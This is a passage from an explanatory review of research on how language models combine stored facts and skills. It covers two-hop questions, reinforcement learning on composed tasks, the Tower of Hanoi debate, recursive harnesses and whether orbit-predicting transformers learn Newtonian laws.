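If this explanation is right, giving the upper layers access to the fact should solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried this in two ways. They trained the upper layers to retrieve the missing facts from hidden states, without showing them any two-hop questions, and accuracy improved substantially. They also built a looped network, in which the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four, so a fact learned in the lower half is also available in the upper half. This network could answer every kind of two-hop question in their test.

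Some failures of ordinary language models look similar. Eden Biran and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model often finds the bridge but doesn't use it. They corrected some of these answers by copying a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to complete the second step.

But timing cannot explain everything. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first would come before the second about half the time. A model whose only problem was order should then get about half of the joint questions right, but theirs did no better than chance. They also forced the right order by training one set of layers on the first facts and a higher set on the second facts, and the model still failed.

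### The bridge in the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the model represented the bridge, the entity that the two facts share, in a form it couldn't use to look up the second fact. A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. This training doesn't require the model to represent Hay the same way in both cases.

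Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found such a mismatch in small networks trained on symbols. They took the hidden state that the first fact produced and put it where the bridge would normally appear in a question about the second fact. The network could not continue from there. To fix this, they added training examples that map the bridge to itself, which in Lena's case would be "Japan → Japan". They call this an identity bridge. Several standard designs then got nearly all the unseen two-hop questions right when there was only one kind of first fact, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of kinds rose to nine.

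It is doubtful whether the networks learned to take two steps, though, because the remedy also worked in a model with a single layer. In that model, each input word adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible answer $y$, and the highest total wins. For the question about Lena,

$$\text{score}(y) = W_{\text{Lena},\,y} + W_{\text{citizenship},\,y} + W_{\text{head of state},\,y}$$

where $W$ is a table with a row for each input word and a column for each answer. The words "head of state" raise the scores of people in general, so "Lena" itself has to favour Naruhito over other people. Training on "Japan → Japan" and "Japan → Naruhito" gives the "Japan" row high scores for both Japan and Naruhito. The "Lena" row needs a high score for Japan as well. Lin and colleagues prove that, in the simplest version of the task, training favours tables whose rows share structure, so the "Lena" row also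 acquires a high score for Naruhito. Without "Japan → Japan", the two rows have too little in common for this to happen.

Lin and colleagues call this solution a shortcut because it links Lena directly to Naruhito without passing through Japan. They report similar links in larger language models that had correctly answered two-hop questions after fine-tuning. This makes Balesni and colleagues' 20% harder to interpret. Their invented people rule out memorised answers, but training on the separate facts might still have linked Nadia directly to the creator of Scala. The model would then have combined the facts during training, not when it received the question.

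### Writing a fact in the form that later layers use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the idea of a mismatched bridge in language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each test replaces a real fact with a false one. In one example, the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya becomes a citizen of Latvia, and the model has to name the official language of her country of citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia", the bridge. With an editing method called CaKE, which adds practice questions designed to teach reasoning with the new fact, it answered "Russian", the correct answer for her original citizenship.

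Shi asked Qwen2.5-7B 213 questions of this type. The model answered 54% correctly with its original facts but only 30% after fine-tuning on the new facts, even though it could repeat almost all of the new facts when asked directly. CaKE's practice questions did not help, and the model answered 27% correctly with them.

To locate the problem, Shi recorded the original model's hidden state at the word "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia". Shi then inserted states like this one into the fine-tuned model, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, and changed nothing else. On one wording of the 213 questions, accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. The fine-tuned model could evidently still retrieve the language that goes with Latvia, but it lacked a hidden state for "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship" that worked like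 the one for "Latvia".

Shi's remedy is to train the model to produce such a state. The method adds a second term to the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here $e$ is the original model's hidden state for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence, and $h$ is the hidden state of the model in training at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". The term is zero when the two states are identical and grows as they move apart. Both states come from layer 24 of 28, because Shi had found that blocking access to the bridge from that layer onwards barely affected the answers, the second step having already used the bridge by then.

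This term alone might also turn other people into Latvians. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, therefore penalises changes to the corresponding hidden states for three other people. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 3\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The training data contain no two-hop questions. Shi calls the method read-equivalent writing, because it stores the new fact in the form that the model has when it reads the name.

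| Model | Original facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Read-equivalent writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% (35%) | 30% (15%) | 71% (50%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% (30%) | 30% (11%) | 62% (45%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% (37%) | 30% (21%) | 63% (53%) |

The figures in brackets come from a stricter way of scoring. Under the standard score, an output of up to ten tokens counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, and the model gets two attempts with different wordings. The model can therefore name Latvia first and then its language, which amounts to a very short chain of thought. Under the stricter score, any output that names the bridge or the old answer counts as wrong. This lowers all the scores, but read-equivalent writing still scores highest.

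The success of Shi's method does seem to depend on the form of the hidden state. When Shi kept everything else the same but trained the bridge towards a state that makes the model output the word "Latvia", accuracy was only 22% to 23% across the three models. This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues failed when they tried to train the bridge directly, since they used the model's representations of the bridge as an output or input word. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things, Shi's method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model could answer only 67% of them even when the question named the real thing.

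Shi's results also support the idea that layer order matters. AlphaEdit, another editing method, stores a new fact in the early layers, where the model can retrieve it when the question names the subject. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 58% of two-hop questions when AlphaEdit had changed the first fact, but only 9% when it had changed the second, whose subject is the bridge that the question doesn't name.

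Shi argues that a newly learned fact can be easier to use than one the model already had because many of the model's own facts are also stored in a form suited to output. In a separate test, Shi used the method to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, without adding any information. Accuracy on two-hop questions whose second steps were not part of the training rose from 75% to 89%.

But the benefit applies only to the facts that Shi rewrote. Rewriting 120 facts of one kind left the model about as likely as before to fail with other facts of that kind, so it had not learned to combine facts in general. The method also damages other knowledge. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B retained only 66% of the facts it had known that were most similar to the edited one, though ordinary fine-tuning was worse, at 42%.

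The method also requires the model to already know the bridge, because the original model supplies the target state. It is unclear how the method could help with Russ, Hay and Showing, where a new model would have no established representation of Hay to copy. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. The experiment in which Shi swaps the hidden state is strong evidence about these models, but others need to repeat it on larger ones.

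### What pre-training has to provide

Zhang and colleagues' small network could use a fact as a second step only if its training data had used that fact this way. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found something similar with ordinary sentences. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained versions of GPT-2 on them from scratch. For one group of people, the training text also included sentences that combined facts, such as one giving the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend without mentioning that the friend is Thierry. For a second group, the text included only the separate biographies.

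Karmim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions about some people from the first group and tested it on the rest. When the combined text sometimes or always left the friend unnamed, the model correctly answered between 54% and 76% of two-hop questions about this group. It never answered more than 2% correctly for the second group, even in versions where it could recall about 80% of the separate facts. Combined text that always named the friend did not help with either group.

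The model may have succeeded with the first group partly by recalling combined facts it had already seen about these people, rather than by joining two separate facts. It also failed on questions that needed three facts, which it might have answered if it had learned a general procedure. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the training probably created associations with particular people.

They also conclude that exposure to combined facts in pre-training is necessary for joining facts without written steps. That seems too strong, because Zhang and colleagues' looped network could use facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example, and Shi's method needed no two-hop training data. Exposure may still be necessary for standard transformers with standard training, which would help explain why Balesni and colleagues' models did better with one real fact. Ordinary text often refers to things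 by description, as in "the creator of the language", so pre-training may already have taught the models to use facts about Scala as a second step.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that large amounts of ordinary text may not teach even a simpler version of the task, in which all the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to combine facts it has stored. Three sentences give people's birth years, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then has to give the birth year of one of these other people. Allen-Zhu trained transformers and other designs with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens.

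Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers got about 50%, and nearly all of the other models scored close to chance. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the larger transformers lost most of their advantage. They had little trouble finding a birth year that the prompt stated directly, so the difficulty came from the extra link.

In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B did combine facts from the prompt, even though the prompt also contained facts about ten other couples. However, they used a version that Meta had refined to follow instructions, while Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pre-training. Meta also trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama models on far more text than Allen-Zhu's models saw. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning early in pre-training instead of leaving them for later stages.

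None of these experiments measured how well the strongest models of 2026 join stored facts. Balesni and colleagues also compared 19 models of different sizes on questions about real people and things, but the newest dated from spring 2025. The models did worse when they had to answer at once than when they could write out the steps, and many got no immediate answers right in most categories of question. The difference appeared to be smaller for larger models, but that may be because they had memorised more of the answers. Balesni and colleagues left out models designed to reason before answering, because a tester can't always stop them from reasoning first.

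## Do written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning supply the missing step?

A language model that has to answer a two-hop question immediately may find the bridge too late, or in a form that its later layers can't use. A chain of thought avoids both problems, because once the model has written the bridge down, it processes it from the lowest layer upwards, like any other word in the text.

Writing out the steps helps more when a question needs more of them. With 39 relations, such as "spouse of" and "employer of", there are about 90 million possible sequences of five, allowing repeats. A model that answers at once may have to learn many of these sequences separately, while a model that writes out its steps needs only the 39 relations and the ability to put them in order. Each step can be of a familiar kind even if the whole question is unlike anything in the model's training.

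A model that writes out its steps still has to choose each next step, though, and it can go wrong at any of them. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and errors are independent and never corrected, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, a model completes twenty steps about 67% of the time and a hundred steps about 13% of the time. If the model checked its work and fixed half of its errors, $p$ would in effect rise to $0.99$, and it would complete twenty steps about 82% of the time.

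An early error can make everything after it wrong. In experiments by He and colleagues, models were given tasks such as starting with the list [1, 2, 3], inserting 4 at position 2, deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3]. A model that puts the 4 in the wrong place will get the final list wrong even if it does every other step correctly. As the problems grew, accuracy fell much more sharply on sequences of operations than on single operations.

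Developers use reinforcement learning to make long chains of thought more reliable. In mathematics and programming, the usual reward depends only on whether the final result is correct, so the model can find its own way of reaching it. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often.

### The case that training only amplifies

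Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They let each model try a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

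$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds only 1% of the time will therefore solve the problem about 92% of the time if it has 256 attempts.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the "base" models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

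Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. If training raises the rate on the easy problem to 90% and lowers the rate on the hard one to zero, average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the easy one.

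Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. Among the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems that the base model had solved, 24 out of 25 had at least one correct chain of thought. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

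Their conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of further training. When a smaller model learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, it solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were allowed. Reinforcement learning can also still be useful, because a person who asks a question wants one good answer. A set of 256 answers that includes a correct one is little help unless there is a way to recognise it.

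### Pairs of invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that reinforcement learning had little to add in such tests because the base models could already do the tasks. They therefore invented a task that no model could have practised. It uses 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of characters. For example, func_16 removes a character that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each character between the marks « and ». Applying func_16 and then func_15 turns "aab" into «a»«b». Applying func_15 first gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's and func_16 then removes nothing.

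Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. The model solved problems with the definitions in the prompt, and they then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what a name like func_16 stood for. Next, they divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group and tested it on combinations from the other. The training problems showed only the functions' names, and the model received a reward only if its final string was correct.

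| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Supervised training on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Practice on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised with more than two.

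Accumulated errors can't explain why practice on single functions failed. That model got about 90% of single functions right, so if it had applied one function after the other with the same accuracy, it would have got about 81% of the pairs right. Yuan and colleagues used another model to classify its answers to problems with three functions. More than half ignored the combination altogether, for example by working out only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this type of error disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes within a single function.

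The supervised model was trained on the same pairs, using correct solutions. Which difference between the methods mattered is unclear. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning also makes a model less likely to repeat its failed attempts, while this kind of supervised training discards them.

Yuan and colleagues then repeated Yue and colleagues' comparison with up to 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the base model again closed the gap. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. This is good evidence that the earlier result depends on the choice of problems. Extra attempts make up for a lack of training if the base model can sometimes solve the problem, but they help much less if it hardly ever combines the parts.

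Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs of functions raised this to 35%, while training on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had the string training but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

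These results still show combination on demand, because the string problems name the functions and give their order. Accuracy also drops quickly as functions are added, from 64% on two functions to 27% on three. If errors on each function were independent, accuracy on three would have been about 51%.

### A pattern removed from training

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, point out that a longer chain of functions tests two abilities at once: taking more steps and arranging steps in a new way. To separate these abilities, they used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a solver can reach 4 from 9, 3 and 1 with 9 ÷ 3 + 1, which has the pattern A/B + C. The solver has to work out which operations to use and how to arrange them.

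Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with all its four-number relatives, such as A/B + C + D and A/(B + C) + D. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the remaining puzzles with three or four numbers. The model still learned to build the missing patterns, first A/B + C and later its longer relatives.

Before this training, the model could already write expressions of the right shape, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training gave it the ability to tell when the pattern would work, in cases where it had never been rewarded for using that pattern. Someone who thinks that reinforcement learning only amplifies existing abilities could say that nothing new appeared, because the model could already write these expressions, but that overlooks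 its new ability to recognize which puzzles need them.

The arrangement of the steps affected how hard they were to learn. With the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 and the target 24, a solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The model has to write "8 ÷" before the expression in brackets, which must equal exactly one third. Park and colleagues found that the small model was right 88% of the time when it used patterns that divide one pair of numbers by another pair, and 61% of the time when it used patterns that divide one number by an expression of three.

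Park and colleagues made this comparison fairer than most by choosing the puzzle patterns first, each about equally often, and then finding numbers to fit them. The usual method picks operations and numbers at random, which produces A + B + C + D far more often than A/(B − C/D). A model might then do badly on the harder pattern just because it had seldom practised it.

### What the model needs beforehand

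In both experiments the models already had the basic skills. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested whether this is necessary. They wrote biographies of invented people and asked questions that combine stored facts with new ones, such as "What is the occupation of the business partner of Global View's new chief editor?" The prompt gives the editor's name, and the model has to remember the partner from its training.

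Cheng and colleagues first tried supervised training on such joint questions, with written-out reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 90% correctly when the sequence of relations was familiar, 76% when familiar relations came in a new sequence, and 18% when the question used a relation absent from the practice questions. The 76% is a good score on new combinations, and accuracy fell sharply only with unfamiliar relations, though Cheng and colleagues interpret the results as memorisation.

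They also trained a model on the separate skills of recalling stored facts and using facts in the prompt. It combined these skills poorly, answering only 35% of the joint questions correctly even when the sequence was familiar. But it improved greatly with reinforcement learning on joint questions, including questions with unfamiliar relations. Reinforcement learning barely improved the model that had started with joint questions, and models that began with only one of the two skills did not generalise well across all the tests.

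Other experiments suggest that separate skills are not always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. The model could solve the individual problems, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five helped only if the earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

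The conflict may come from the difficulty of the practice problems. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs, some of which it could already solve. A model that starts with chains of three to five parts may succeed so rarely that it gets almost no rewards to learn from.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, express this condition mathematically. Suppose that a useful step appears in a share $q$ of a model's attempts. Attempts with the step succeed with probability $a$, and attempts without it succeed with probability $b$. Among the successful attempts, the step is then more common than it was overall, by

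$$\frac{q(1-q)(a-b)}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

If the missing step appears in 1% of a model's attempts and raises the chance of success from 5% to 50%, it will appear in about 9% of the successful ones. Reinforcing the successful attempts makes the step more common, and the process can repeat. But reinforcement learning cannot reward a step that the model never tries.

This suggests that training can create a new ability by amplifying existing ones. Suppose a problem needs five steps and a model takes each of them correctly 10% of the time. It will get all five right once in 100,000 attempts on average, so even 1,024 attempts would give it only about a 1% chance of success. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 59% of the time. Training has only amplified steps the model could already take, but the model can now solve problems it would almost never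 have solved before.

Kong and colleagues also ran experiments with string functions. The model did best when supervised examples covered every function as part of some combination and reinforcement learning then concentrated on combinations missing from those examples. When the researchers left a function out of reinforcement learning, performance suffered, and practising that function alone did not restore it. The model needed to practise combinations that used the function. The supervised experiments with modules that never mixed also suggest that models need to train on combinations.

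He et al. found that practice on single skills did not reliably carry over to combined tasks. In the reverse direction, reinforcement learning on sequences of operations preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. The gap between the two kinds of training was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge later. The model trained on single operations was nearly perfect at those operations, but its accuracy on the whole task fell to near zero as the task grew longer. Supervised training on worked solutions did well on problems of the practised size but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better.

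So models need practice at combining the parts as well as at each part alone. It is still unclear how much practice at combining has to come before reinforcement learning begins, but it probably depends on how often the model succeeds at the start.

### Three kinds of new problem in mathematics

String functions and lists are simple, and mathematical problems seldom state which skills they need. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, trained models on narrow types of mathematics problem and tested them on problems that differed in one of three ways:

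- **Explorative:** the test needs a familiar method on a harder case. A model that practised counting rectangles inside a regular octagon has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure.
- **Compositional:** the test needs two skills that the model practised separately. After finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$, which is $x^2+1$.
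- **Transformative:** the familiar method becomes hopeless and the model has to find another.

In the practice problems for one transformative example, the model has to count the words of a given length that can be made from a small stock of letters. It can do this by listing the cases according to how often each letter appears. The test problem is to count the words of length $n$ made from three letters, each available $n-1$ times. The number of cases now grows with $n$, but it is much easier to take the $3^n$ words that would be possible without limits on the letters and subtract the three that use a single letter throughout, which gives $3^n-3$.

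Reinforcement learning brought clear gains on explorative problems but limited gains on compositional ones. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that the trained models often scored over 69% on each of two skills separately, but did not reliably do as well on problems that needed both. Accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings.

The compositional result is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it looks, because these models practised each skill in isolation, the same kind of training that failed with the string functions. The result confirms that isolated practice is not enough, but it doesn't show whether practising some combinations would have helped the models with others.

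The transformative result is harder to dismiss. Listing cases works on the practice problems, so training rewards it and does little to encourage other methods. In Kong and colleagues' formula, $q$ for the new method may be close to zero, and $a-b$ is small as long as the old method succeeds. Solving this problem would take practice problems on which listing cases fails, or some other way to encourage exploration, rather than better rewards for correct answers.

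### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a much-discussed paper from researchers at Apple, questioned whether models that write long chains of thought can reliably follow a rule. One of its tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. A larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.

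The solution is an example of composition. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the seven back on top of it. The player moves the seven in the same way, by first moving the top six, and so on. A puzzle with $N$ disks needs at least $2^N-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

The models had to write out every move, and they began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard. Apple's researchers took the results as evidence that the models' reasoning breaks down as problems become more complex.

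Critics replied that writing out a list of moves is not the same as solving the puzzle. A model can produce only a limited amount of text, and the solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, wrote a short program to print that solution, with "very high accuracy" and in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the rule, but they may have recalled a program they had already seen, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook programming exercise.

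Apple's researchers answered that the models failed long before running out of space. With ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves, and with eight disks, around move 40. The researchers also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their experiments. Their reply answers the objection about output limits, at least for the smaller puzzles.

But we would also expect a model that knows the rule and sometimes slips to fail early. If a model made an independent error on 1% of its moves, it would have an even chance of going wrong by move 69, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would solve the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts. To solve it half the time, the model would need to get more than 99.9% of its moves right. We therefore can't tell from the position of the first error whether a model lacks the rule or applies it unreliably.

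*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also points out that some of the original puzzles had no solution. Every standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle has one, so this criticism must concern another puzzle, such as River Crossing, in which a group has to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle is not a mistake, so the results for those puzzles should not count. This criticism does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

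The two sides were partly measuring different things. Apple's researchers required the model both to know the rule and to apply it hundreds of times without error. The critics had the model write down the rule and left the repetition to a computer, which could apply it reliably.

### Leaving part of the work to a program

Developers can build that division of labour into the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. In an ordinary harness, everything the model has read and done goes back into its prompt, so the prompt gets longer and less like anything in training. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studied an alternative called a Recursive Language Model.

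Suppose the task is to count how many of several thousand questions in a file ask about a place. The work divides as follows:

1. The harness keeps the file outside the prompt, where the model can inspect parts of it.
2. The main or "root" model decides how to divide the task and writes a short program to do it.
3. The program cuts the file into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model.
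4. Each copy reads its piece and judges which questions ask about a place.
5. The program stores the answers and adds them up.

The root model therefore plans the combination, and the other copies supply the judgements that ordinary code can't make. The surrounding program carries out the combination by repeating the step, keeping the intermediate results and joining them. If the file becomes eight times longer, the root model can write almost the same program, and each copy still gets a piece of familiar size. Even if the whole task is new, no single call to the model handles anything very unusual.

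Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. With the Recursive Language Model harness, its performance on the long tasks rose along with that on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks better but improved less on the long ones. Some strategies also carried over to different material, for example from sorting questions by type to recognising spam.

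The benefit was much smaller when the new tasks had a different structure. On eight harder sets of tasks, the training raised the same model's average score in the harness from 15.3 to 22.3. But the model scored 22.6 without the harness or the extra training, so combining them did not improve its score on these tasks.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by teaching suitable plans directly. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find a program for each type of task and to construct artificial practice tasks that the same program would solve. Fine-tuning on such examples raised the average score of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 46.1 to 58.5. But Opus 5.5 had done much of the planning in advance, using separate examples of the task types in the test, so this is weaker evidence that the smaller model can work out for itself how to divide an unfamiliar problem.

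In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues joined four tasks so that each correct answer unlocked the next. They chose tasks that the fine-tuned model solved individually 97.5% of the time. If its errors were independent, it should have completed all four about 90% of the time, but it did so only 55.2% of the time when it worked through them in one long record. Hinting that it should pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system lowered this rate to 47.2%. Training it to do this raised the rate to 77.5%. When they gave the same training to the original Qwen3.8-27B, which solved the individual tasks only 57.7% of the time, its success rate on all four fell from 19.3% to 9.9%.

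## Does accurate prediction mean that a system has learned how things work?

The experiments so far mostly test whether a system can combine parts it has already learned. Extracting a law that nobody stated is a different ability, and the usual example comes from astronomy. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predicted the planets' positions very accurately but did not explain why the orbits have this shape. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that applies to much more than planets.

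A network trained to predict orbits could describe the curves well, as Kepler did, or represent what produces them, as Newton did. In the second case it would have a world model, an internal representation of the state and laws of a domain rather than a list of successful predictions.

### What Newton's law adds

Newton's law gives the force $F$ with which two bodies attract each other:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

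Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the bodies, $r$ is the distance between their centres and $G$ is a fixed number. Dividing the force on a body by its mass gives its acceleration, and Kepler's ellipses follow from that.

The same formula covers falling bodies and the tides, which Kepler's laws of planetary motion do not. A stone dropped near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller. That is about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which is the acceleration that keeps the Moon in its orbit. The tides occur because the side of the Earth that faces the Moon is about 59 Earth radii from it and the far side about 61. The Moon therefore pulls roughly 7% harder on the near side, and this difference stretches the oceans.

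To learn Newton's law of gravitation, a system would have to represent the masses of the bodies and the distances between them, and use one rule to calculate the force between every pair. It would also need their velocities to predict how they move. A system that only fits ellipses to orbits does not need to represent masses or forces.

Different laws can sometimes produce the same data. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a planet on a circular orbit. Gravity could hold it there, but so could a spring-like force that grows with distance. The two motions would be identical, so a learner could predict the orbit perfectly without knowing which force was at work. The motions would differ if the planet were released from rest at twice the distance. The spring-like force would be eight times as strong as gravity there, and the planet would fall back to its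 original distance in about 17% of the time that one orbit took, compared with 41% under gravity.

*Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) makes a similar point about models trained at several strengths of gravity. Low error at those strengths does not limit the error at another strength unless we assume something about how gravity affects motion. A ball in free flight is an easy case because its motion depends linearly on gravity, so two strengths are enough to determine the relationship.

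### A test that uses new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position either every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions.

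The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were absent from its training. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network learned new tasks, using what they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples always fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt. A physicist who knew Newton's laws would use the masses, positions and velocities to extend a few examples to new cases. If the network had learned the same laws, it should do the same after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

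The simplest version uses a walker on a strip of five squares. The walker starts on square 1, and each instruction is "left", "right" or "stay". "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state. The experimenter gives each square a label of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tunes the model on 100 labelled sequences and asks it to label others. The experimenter then starts again with new labels, 100 times in all. Two scores describe the results:

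$$R = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$D\text{-}IB = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the true state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the model's predicted label after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The first score, R-IB, is the chance that the model gives the same label to two sequences that end in the same state. D-IB is the chance that it gives different labels to two sequences that end in different states. Both are needed, because a model that always predicted 0 would get a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

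Solar systems don't come in a small number of states, so the orbit version measures how close two predictions are:

$$\hat I(x,x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x)-\hat m_D(x'))^2\big]$$

The average is over 100 small datasets. In each, the quantity to predict is a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues compare this value with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly. If the network generalized from the examples in line with Newton's laws, the two values would agree for every pair, but they did not. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

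### The laws that came out

The most striking results concern the force itself. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed. For one sample of systems, the search returned a formula that simplifies to

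$$F \propto \frac{r}{1+m_2 r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$$

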